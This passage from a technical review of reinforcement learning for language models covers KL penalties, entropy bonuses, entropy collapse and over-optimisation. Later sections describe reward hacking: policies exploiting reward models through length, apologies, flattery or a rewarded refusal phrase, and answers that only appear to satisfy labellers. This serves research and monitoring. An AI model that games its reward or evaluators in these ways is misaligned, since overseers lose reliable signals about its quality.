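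The other two combinations were stable, and k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy. At β = 0.05, its average relative gain over k3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for Qwen, but 16% and 4% for Llama, so the direction of the result is more convincing than its size. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a recipe for training software agents, also puts k1 in the reward and uses k3 only as a diagnostic. RLHF has subtracted k1 from the reward since 2019, and the algebra doesn't depend on the source of the score, so there is no obvious reason to change this in preference training.

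The best strength for the KL penalty probably depends on the source of the score. In Shah and colleagues' runs, which used a checker, smaller values of β gave higher accuracy. A checker is hard to exploit, so there is less for the penalty to prevent, and these results are weak evidence about how small β can safely be with a reward model. Even with a checker, the penalty helped when training was asynchronous and answers came from policies several updates old. Some of those runs were unstable without it.

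*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) has evidence from reward models. It examines reference resets, which replace the reference model with the current policy from time to time. If training reaches the optimum after each reset, the policy after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi^{(k)}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(k\,r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

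the same as for a single run with a penalty of β/k. In the experiments, the reward model's score fitted this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a smaller β. Two penalties with the same theoretical optimum can therefore lead to policies of different quality, because real training doesn't reach the optimum.

### An entropy bonus can favour thousands of bad tokens

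PPO's optional entropy bonus adds the entropy at each position to the clipped objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[L_t^{\text{clip}}+c\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big].$$

The coefficient $c$ sets the strength of the entropy bonus. The program can compute the entropy exactly from the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Like a KL penalty in the loss, the bonus doesn't enter the advantage, so a token gets no credit for leading to a later position where the policy is uncertain.

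With four possible tokens, a peaked distribution of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.168, while a flat one has an entropy of 1.386. A flat distribution over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has an entropy of 11.5.

Suppose two words would suit the next position and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, for an entropy of 0.69. Moving 5% of the probability to 100,000 unsuitable tokens, spread evenly, raises the entropy to 1.43. This increase of 0.74 is larger than the 0.69 gained by moving from complete certainty to an even choice between the two good words. Each unsuitable token would have a probability of only one in two million, but a 300-token answer sampled this way would contain about 15 of them.

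The effect of the entropy bonus is also very sensitive to its coefficient $c$. For a single choice, the best policy with the bonus picks each token with probability proportional to $\exp(r/c)$, where $r$ is the token's reward. A token that earns 1 point more than every alternative is therefore $\exp(1/c)$ times as likely as each of them.

| Alternatives | Term | Total probability of the alternatives |
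|---|---|---|
| 10 | Entropy bonus, $c=0.1$ | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | Entropy bonus, $c=0.1$ | 82% |
| 100,000 | Entropy bonus, $c=0.05$ | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.000005% |

The last row assumes that the reference model gives the alternatives a combined probability of 0.1%. An entropy coefficient that is harmless in a game with ten bad moves can fill a language model's answers with nonsense, and halving it removes nearly all the effect. The KL penalty avoids this problem because the reference model gives unsuitable tokens very little probability.

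*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) makes a similar argument for whole answers. It proves an upper limit on how far a policy trained with the bonus can fall short of the best one. If only one answer is optimal, the part of this limit due to the bonus is $c\,T\log|\mathcal A|$, where $T$ is the answer's length in tokens and $|\mathcal A|$ is the size of the vocabulary. For 300 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a coefficient of 0.002, this part is 6.9, far more than a checker's maximum reward of 1. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the limit grows with answer length and vocabulary size, which is why increasing either makes the bonus riskier. In a toy problem with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

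### Null results, and a bonus over plausible tokens

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried four entropy bonus coefficients on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little influence on entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy over the other runs. A KL penalty in the loss also stabilised entropy, but it lowered accuracy.

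Shen's method, AEnt, computes the entropy only over the policy's more likely tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. It also adjusts the coefficient during training, raising it when entropy drops below a chosen range and lowering it when entropy rises above. Shen trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. These are the average accuracies on six tests:

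| Method | Qwen2.5-Math | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.0% | 61.6% |
| With an ordinary entropy bonus | 45.2% | 62.5% |
| With AEnt | 46.8% | 64.4% |

AEnt also reached GRPO's best score in 35 GPU-hours instead of 57 for the first model, and 186 instead of 237 for the second. These figures are from each run's best checkpoint, chosen by test score. It isn't clear that the smaller set of tokens explains the gain. Shen left out the least likely 25% or 33% of tokens, and dropping a third of a 100,000-token vocabulary reduces the logarithm of its size only from 11.5 to 11.1, so a much stricter limit would fit the theory better.

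The null results may not hold for reward models, which can reward variety in ways a final-answer check cannot. But the vocabulary is just as large in preference training, so the hazard it creates remains. The PPO-max recipe, whose developers compared both terms in RLHF, keeps the KL penalty.

### Why entropy collapses

Without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, entropy usually falls quickly at the start of training and stays low, which is known as entropy collapse. Cui and colleagues trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming with verifiable rewards. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

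They explain the fall with a formula for one small policy-gradient step at learning rate $\eta$:

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a\mid s),\;\pi(a\mid s)A(s,a)\big).$$

It assumes that every token in every state has its own logit, which isn't true of a language model. Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, which happens when likely tokens tend to have high advantages. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.6 and an advantage of +2, and "Sydney" has 0.4 and −3, the covariance is 0.234 and entropy falls. If the two probabilities are swapped, the advantages become +3 and −2 and the covariance becomes −0.234, so entropy rises until "Canberra" reaches a probability of one half, and falls after that.

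A pre-trained model's confident choices are often good, so the covariance is usually positive. In Cui and colleagues' test with Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed positive throughout, closely tracked the fall in entropy, and was larger on easier problems. It was also concentrated in a few tokens, averaging 0.003 over all tokens at the first step but 5.65 over the top 0.02%.

Accuracy was predictable from entropy in these runs. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve

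$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $R$ is accuracy and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. The curve implies a ceiling of $b-a$ when entropy reaches zero. For Qwen2.5 models, fitting it to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. They caution that the relationship isn't universal, since other training set-ups have produced different patterns.

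Falling entropy is partly a sign of successful learning. For example, a trained policy should assign nearly all its probability to Canberra when asked for the capital of Australia. Falling entropy is harmful when the policy concentrates its probability on some answers before it has sampled better ones, because it then stops producing the better answers and PPO cannot reinforce them.

### Asymmetric clipping and covariance limits

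PPO's upper clipping limit restrains rare tokens with positive advantages, which are the ones that could raise entropy. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value. A token that starts at 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012, but a token that starts at 0.9 can never reach it, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. Clip-higher raises the upper limit, typically from 1.2 to 1.28, and leaves the lower limit unchanged.

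*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the effects of the upper and lower clipping limits. Clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy, and clipping at the lower limit raises it by preventing further reductions in the probability of tokens with negative advantages. The pattern appeared with real rewards on a 3-billion-parameter model and with random rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so clipping can change entropy even when the rewards contain no information.

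Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov method randomly selects high-covariance tokens, 0.02% of all tokens, and leaves them out of the update. Their KL-Cov method instead takes the 0.2% or 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance and, on those tokens, penalises the policy for moving away from the one that wrote the answers. The table gives plain averages of accuracy on seven mathematics tests, all with verifiable rewards.

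| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1% | 45.2% |
| Clip-higher, upper limit 1.28 | 39.8% | 46.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7% | 50.6% |
| KL-Cov | 41.1% | 51.6% |

The averages Cui and colleagues report differ slightly and rank KL-Cov first for both models. Clip-higher helped early in training but later became unstable.

Later experience with Clip-Cov is mixed. *What Broke & Why* describes an agent run in which Clip-Cov kept entropy falling slowly, from about 0.73 to 0.64, without harming accuracy. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on a mathematics test at step 3,600 but 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and nearly all ended without a final answer. By then most updates had no reward differences to learn from, so the run never recovered.

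That comparison also casts doubt on whether entropy is a useful target. One method drove entropy almost to zero early on and still scored 71.0% on the same test with the 7-billion-parameter model. Methods that kept more entropy were not consistently more accurate.

Other remedies also act on particular tokens. *UloRL* (2025) excludes from training the tokens in correct answers that the policy already predicts with high confidence, and entropy then rose instead of falling in all three models tested. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method that trains only on tokens where the policy is uncertain. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reviews work suggesting that sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the distribution during generation, postpones entropy collapse but does not prevent it.

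### Curiosity bonuses from the critic

An entropy bonus encourages randomness everywhere. A curiosity bonus tries to direct exploration towards answers that training has rarely covered. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, give PPO's critic several output heads on one shared network and train each head on a different random part of the data. Where the heads disagree, the critic has probably seen few similar answers. The method adds this disagreement to the advantage:

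$$\hat A_t+\omega\,\min\Big(\frac{|\hat A_t|}{\kappa},\;\alpha\,\text{std}_j\,\hat V_j(s_{t+1})\Big).$$

Here $\hat V_j$ is the prediction of head $j$, and $\omega$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the curiosity bonus. The cap, set by $\kappa$, limits the bonus to a fraction of the advantage's size so that it doesn't outweigh the reward. Unlike a baseline, the bonus depends on the chosen token and is meant to change what training favours.

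Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. Ordinary PPO averaged 46.5% on four tests. Using two heads gave 46.6%, while using four, eight and 16 heads gave 48.5%, 48.1% and 48.6% respectively.

The heads disagreed less as training went on and more on unfamiliar questions, as expected if disagreement measures novelty. However, training each head on all the data worked about as well as training each on half (48.5% against 48.4% with four heads). Averaging several heads also changes the critic's predictions, so the bonus may not account for the whole gain.

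A second bonus, which needs no critic, rewards an answer for being unlikely under the policy, measured by the average of $-\log\pi$ over its tokens. This is a one-sample estimate of the policy's entropy per token, placed in the reward instead of the loss. The program again caps the bonus relative to the size of the reward. Training then favours the less likely answers among the correct ones, and most discourages the more likely answers among the wrong ones. With GRPO, adding the bonus and removing it abruptly partway through training raised the average from 48.2% to 50.6%. Keeping it at full strength throughout gave 48.2%, the same as training without it.

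A curiosity bonus carries an extra risk when a reward model scores the answers, because answers that are new to the critic may also be ones that the reward model scores unreliably. A KL penalty would partly counteract the bonus.

### Will the finished model still give varied answers?

Maximising reward alone gives a language model no incentive to spread probability over more than one answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this objective turns the model into a degenerate distribution.

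This can happen even to answers that are equally good. Suppose two good answers score 1 and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a bad one scores 0 and has a probability of 0.1. Both good answers have an advantage of +0.1. But a policy-gradient step changes each logit in proportion to probability times advantage, so the first answer's logit rises twice as much as the second's. The policy shifts towards the answer that was already more likely, although both score the same. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the objective itself and argues that a KL penalty merely opposes it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, which makes the policy produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

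A KL penalty preserves some variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the optimal policy gives every answer a probability above zero if the reference model does. That guarantee is weak, because the probability can be tiny. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one scores a point higher. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that labellers would prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. With β = 1, the optimal policy also chooses it 73% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 raises its odds to about 22,000 to 1.

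The penalty also preserves the reference model's preferences. If two answers score the same and the reference model prefers one nine to one, so does the optimal policy, at any β. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that swapping the direction of the KL divergence doesn't reliably fix this, despite the common belief that one direction covers many kinds of answer and the other settles on one. They find that with weak regularisation or equal verifiable rewards, both directions tend to specify a concentrated target distribution, so better optimisation would produce less varied answers.

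An entropy bonus spreads probability over tokens, which doesn't necessarily produce different answers. A policy can have high token entropy and still recommend the same recipe every time, if it keeps rewording the instructions. Much of the added randomness can also be noise.

On problems with checkable answers, one test of useful variety is whether at least one of many attempts succeeds. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the 7-billion-parameter model with the best single-answer accuracy solved 92.6% of problems at least once in 64 tries, while a less accurate model trained with KL-Cov solved 94.0%. Dai and colleagues found that the bonus for surprising answers raised the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 16 tries from 41.9% to 48.5%, while average accuracy rose less, from 20.8% to 23.3%.

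Neither experiment used a reward model, and open-ended answers have no equivalent check. A better test for preference training would be to sample many answers to each prompt, have people count the distinct ideas among the good ones, and compare KL penalties and entropy bonuses at the same average quality.

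## How does estimator error affect training and the final model?

An update can go wrong because the gradient estimate is noisy, the advantages are biased, or the reward model doesn't accurately reflect human preferences. Noise slows training or makes it unstable, but more samples reduce it. Bias pushes the policy in a wrong direction regardless of the number of samples. Reward model errors also push the policy in a wrong direction, even when every advantage is exact, and a better estimator may only help the policy exploit those errors sooner.

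### Splitting the error

Let $\hat g$ be the gradient estimate from one batch, $g_{\text{RM}}$ the exact gradient of the expected reward-model score, and $g^*$ the exact gradient of what people would prefer. Then

$$\hat g-g^*=\underbrace{\hat g-\mathbb{E}[\hat g]}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\hat g]-g_{\text{RM}}}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{g_{\text{RM}}-g^*}_{\text{reward-model error}}.$$

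Suppose the policy is equally likely to give an accurate answer or a flattering one. People would score the accurate answer one point higher, so $g^*$ for the accurate answer's logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. The reward model scores the flattering answer 0.4 points higher, so $g_{\text{RM}}$ is −0.1. If the advantages are unbiased and the gradient estimate from a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.5, noise makes the update favour the accurate answer 42% of the time with one answer per batch. This falls to 16% with 25 answers and about 2% with 100, because averaging reduces the noise but not the reward model's error.

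A biased critic might shift the average advantage estimate from −0.1 to −0.15 or −0.05. A larger batch would not correct this shift, but a λ closer to 1 or a better critic would reduce it. Neither change would correct errors in the reward model.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) reports an experiment with no estimator noise or bias. The policy was a tiny transformer that solved 64 single-digit multiplication problems. It had only 100 possible answers, so the program could compute the exact gradient with an exact baseline. The reward was verifiable but flawed, because the checker accepted both the correct product and one wrong number for each problem. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong number, training cut this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong number, the share ended at 16% on average,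 with individual runs between 2% and 56%. At three times the learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points.

The problems share one set of parameters, so accepting the wrong number on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. A reward model that overrates long or apologetic answers probably does so on most prompts, which would resemble the harmful case. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes such a run, in which the reward model had learned to give apologies high scores, the policy apologised persistently, and training collapsed.

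Random verifier errors matter much less than systematic ones. Li and colleagues cite one study in which verifier noise of up to 20% lowered validation reward by at most a point, and another in which systematic errors caused delays, plateaus or collapse in training.

### *Secrets of RLHF*: higher rewards without better answers

The 2023 report *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, by researchers at Fudan University and ByteDance, is an early and detailed account of what goes wrong in PPO training with a reward model. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model on a million instructions, then ran PPO on about 28,000 prompts that tested helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained the reward model on comparisons labelled by hired annotators.

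With an ordinary PPO implementation, the reward rose and the training losses converged smoothly, but human and GPT-4 judges did not find the answers correspondingly better. The policy had settled into fixed patterns that earned unusually high scores, which the researchers call pattern collapse. Longer answers, a rising KL divergence from the starting model, and falling perplexity revealed the collapse. (Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about its own tokens, so it falls as the policy assigns them higher probability.) The distribution of scores kept its shape while training was stable and developed a long tail after the collapse.

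The reward kept rising, so neither noise nor bias had stopped PPO from increasing it. The longer answers also suggest that the problem lay in the reward model, because a critic copied from the reward model would more likely have shortened them, as in the collapse that led to VC-PPO. The researchers examined the test pairs on which the reward model and the annotators disagreed most. In Chinese, the response with the higher score was notably longer and often contained made-up facts. In English, the reward model penalized honest admissions of ignorance. For a prompt requesting a recipe for the Iraqi dish kleicha, it scored a confident but inaccurate description above a response that asked for more details.

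The researchers then changed one part of PPO at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Divide rewards by a running standard deviation | The same pattern as without it |
| Normalise and clip rewards | Steadier; looser limits gave higher rewards later, but not better answers |
| Normalise and clip advantages | Much like clipping rewards, but harder to tune |
| Change the clipping range of the probability ratio | Little effect |
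| Limit the size of the whole gradient | No clear difference |
| Start the critic from the fine-tuned model instead of the reward model | Similar results after the early steps |
| Pre-train the critic | Steadier training |
| Add a KL penalty of 0.05 | Long-lasting stability |
| Add an entropy bonus | Stable if tuned well, but a 10% change in its clipping threshold made training fail |

Starting PPO from a model without supervised fine-tuning failed outright. When the researchers compared values of λ, the estimates varied less with λ = 0 and more with λ = 1, but training was numerically less stable with λ = 0. They used λ = 0.9 everywhere else because earlier work had. That is a weak reason to choose it, since λ = 0.9 halves the weight of a TD error every 6.6 tokens.

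The KL penalty and the entropy bonus were the only changes that kept long runs stable. Both limit how far the policy can move, but neither makes the advantages more accurate. The researchers recommend the KL penalty because it needs less delicate tuning and they saw no clear benefit from using the entropy bonus instead.

The final recipe, PPO-max, normalises and clips rewards using their running mean and variance, then adds the KL penalty. The critic starts from the reward model and trains alone before PPO begins. The recipe also clips the critic's loss, limits the gradient's size, keeps few old samples, and mixes in ordinary next-token training to preserve general language skills. Training was stable for 10,000 steps.

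On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, annotators preferred the English PPO-max model 62% of the time and the fine-tuned model it started from 5% of the time, with ties making up the rest. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the English model's losses to the ChatGPT of mid-2023 on harmful prompts fell from 45% to 24%. PPO-max is designed to keep training stable, which the researchers concede doesn't guarantee a better model. They also didn't compare it with a well-tuned method without a critic, so the results don't show how much the critic contributed.

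### When the reward model barely separates the answers

Training can also be slow without any estimator error. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low reward variance, meaning that the reward model gives similar scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. Reward variance, which is distinct from the variance of the gradient estimate, measures the score differences that the policy learns from, so a low value slows training.

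The connection is easy to derive if each answer has its own logit. The exact gradient for answer $i$ is then its probability times its advantage, and therefore

$$\|\nabla V\|^2=\sum_i p_i^2(r_i-V)^2\;\le\;\sum_i p_i(r_i-V)^2=\text{Var}(r).$$

Suppose one reward model scores two equally likely answers 0 and 1, and another scores them 0.50 and 0.51. The gradient for the better answer is 0.25 with the first model and 0.0025 with the second. Both models rank the answers correctly, so they would get the same score on a test of accuracy.

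For language models, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$. A reward variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum time ten times as long. The gradient is small and can't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives are small too. AdamW offsets part of this slowdown, but only where the gradient shrinks for all prompts in common.

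To test this, they used a strong existing reward model in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of comparisons that came from the policy's own answers. They made a sixth by reducing the spread of the existing model's scores without changing the ranking. They then trained Pythia-2.8B using RLOO for six epochs, with three runs per reward model. All the models' scores were on a common scale. The table shows some of them.

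| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The stand-in for human judgement | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

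The squeezed model improved the policy far more slowly than less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only six reward models, and the squeezed model, with perfect accuracy and tiny variance, lowers the correlation with accuracy by itself. Even so, accuracy alone is a poor guide. In a second experiment with public reward models, which one worked best depended on the language model being trained. The one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score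 every time, but it was inaccurate and produced no matching gain in true reward.

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes adjusting the scores to raise their variance. Like GRPO's division by the standard deviation, this could enlarge errors in the scores.

### Some reward errors are harmless, and a few help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, classifies reward errors by their effect on training. It shows that a wrong score usually does no harm if it is below the policy's average, because the answer still loses probability. A wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never writes has little effect for a limited time, because the gradient weights each answer by its probability.

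An error can even speed up learning. Suppose a mediocre answer has a probability of 0.6 and a true reward of 0.5, the best answer has a probability of 0.05 and a true reward of 1, and all other answers have a true reward of 0. The policy's average reward is 0.35. The mediocre answer's logit then grows at a rate of 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 and the best answer's at 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.033, so the policy shifts towards the mediocre answer at first. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.05. The mediocre answer's logit then falls, and the best answer's grows faster, at 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.048.

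The proofs assume exact gradients, a single prompt and a simple policy. Shang and colleagues also built accuracy measures that count harmful errors more heavily. These usually predicted the result of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Over-optimisation: the true score rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training optimizes a policy too far against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so they used scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with these "gold" scores and used them to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran PPO against each proxy, mostly without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

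The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the gold score under PPO followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The gold score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is 1.79 at a KL of 20, and the score falls back to zero at a KL of 148. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their peak was later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion but peaked at almost the same KL.

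A KL penalty acted like early stopping, ending the drift sooner but not raising the gold score at a given KL. Gao and colleagues suspect this result depends on the settings. The reference resets described in the previous section did improve the true reward, so the curve of gold score against KL can change.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but doesn't fall.

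Reward errors on rare answers are hard to spot before training. In a toy example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the worst of three answers has the highest reward but only a 2% chance under the starting model, so reward and quality still correlate in ordinary samples. If that answer scored one point more than both others, the optimal policy with a KL penalty of 0.2 would give it 75% of the time. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly concludes that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring answers, and that a reward model that ranks only the top 10% correctly can get close to the best possible win rate.

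Whether true performance eventually falls as training optimizes a proxy depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that training moves towards. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example where it doesn't have to fall, a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere.

How far is it safe to go with a given amount of preference data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true reward is at most

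$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards and $p$ the chance that a response suits a given prompt. With $p$ = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the limit stops rising at a KL of 7.6. A million comparisons would raise the ceiling by only 14%. The square-root form fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. Those experiments picked the best of several answers or reweighted the starting policy, however, and Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL for the same improvement. The slow growth with data should carry over to PPO, but not the figure of 7.6.

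Collecting new human comparisons and retraining the reward model on them delays the peak. Under Gao and colleagues' assumptions, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains.

### Does a better estimator make a better model?

Because of over-optimisation, the effect of estimator error depends on when training stops. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grows in proportion to steps. Suppose a run with a noisy estimator reaches the made-up curve's peak true score of 1.79 at step 1,000, and a run with a better estimator moves along the curve twice as fast, peaking at step 500. If both stop at step 1,000, the run with the better estimator finishes with a true score of 1.10. If each stops at its peak, the run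 with the better estimator produces the same model in half as many steps.

A less noisy advantage estimator might also produce a slightly better final model. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise its KL divergence from the initial policy without affecting its proxy or true reward score. Random steps must include many such changes, so part of a noisy run's KL probably comes from changes that don't improve the model. None of these studies varied only the noise and compared the true scores at equal proxy reward.

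The closest evidence from RLHF suggests that a less noisy baseline doesn't prevent over-optimisation. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Pythia-1B on Reddit summaries using Dr. GRPO, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. As the policy drifted, the proxy's accuracy on its answers fell towards 50%, which is chance level. More and more advantages had the wrong sign, and the gold score collapsed while the proxy score rose. Averaging over more answers per prompt made no clear difference. The win rate against human summaries was 26% with groups of four, 21% with eight and 23% with 16, though larger groups also meant fewer prompts because the batch size stayed the same. On a set of general instructions, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell from 38% before training to 27% after.

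Their remedy deliberately makes the advantages less faithful to the reward model. For each answer, it calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip the sign of the advantage. If a small change is enough, the answer's weight shrinks or even turns negative. This raised the win rate on summaries from 21% to 60% for Pythia-1B with almost no extra computation. It made no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model (66% against 67%), and it didn't prevent collapse when the KL penalty was very weak. The researchers also chose each method's settings using the gold model's evaluations, which aren't available in ordinary training.

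*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared estimators under a reward designed to be exploited. The models answered questions about images and earned +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. A larger model judged 67–68% of RLOO's outputs to be reward hacking, and 48–53% of GRPO's. This is consistent with the idea that a more faithful estimator leads a model to exploit a flawed reward sooner, but step size may explain it just as well. If only one answer in a group of four uses the phrase, RLOO gives it an advantage of 6 and GRPO gives it 1.73. GRPO might have caught up in a longer run. The reward was also automatic and extreme, so the ranking is weak evidence about training with reward models learned from human comparisons.

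Which estimator is more prone to reward hacking also varies by model. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compared GRPO with A2C, an older method that uses a critic. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, A2C's reward rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while its win rate fell, and GRPO stayed stable. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, GRPO exploited the reward model and A2C didn't. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, neither exploited the reward model for long. The estimator affects how quickly the policy reaches a flaw in the reward model, but the run needs monitoring whichever estimator is used.

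### What the training logs can reveal

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the gradients of two half-batches | Noise | Bias and reward-model error, which both halves share |
| Explained variance, or the critic's predictions against fresh continuations | A poor critic | Whether the scores are right |
| Spread of scores within each prompt | Prompts with little to learn from | Whether the gaps are real |
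| KL, answer length, perplexity and entropy | Drift and collapse into fixed patterns | Whether the change is an improvement |
| A growing tail of very high scores | Answers the reward model may overrate | The difference between overrated and excellent |
| The reward model's accuracy on new human comparisons of current answers | Reward-model error | Mistakes that the labellers share |

The half-batch test takes little compute. If the batch size equals the noise scale ν from the comparison of PPO and GRPO, the gradients from the two halves should have a cosine similarity of about 1/3. If the similarity is near zero, training needs more answers per update or a better baseline.

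*What Broke & Why* recommends standard responses to some warning signs in GRPO training: Dr. GRPO's changes when answers gradually get longer and easy prompts dominate, resampling when more and more prompts yield answers with identical scores, and a higher upper clipping limit when entropy falls early. This advice comes mainly from tasks with verifiable rewards. A reward model may give longer answers higher scores, and changing the estimator won't fix that.

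A few signals give indirect evidence of the reward model's reliability. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* finds that gradient size correlates with the reward model's accuracy during RLHF, and that the reward model is more reliable in flatter regions. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* shows that the policy's internal representations of over-optimised answers are recognisably similar. Either signal could prompt a closer check, which would still require someone to read the answers.

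Yao and colleagues suggest having an independent judge check the answers whose score rose during training, then comparing their failure rate with the rate among all answers. If the first rate is higher, the gains in reward are coming disproportionately from failures. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements together with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

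Checking whether the reward model's scores match human preferences requires new human judgements of the current policy's answers. Metrics computed only from the policy, the critic and the reward model cannot show this, and old comparisons cover answers the policy may no longer produce. Gao and colleagues note that new judgements can also mislead, because labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they wanted. A policy that has learned to produce such answers will pass the check.
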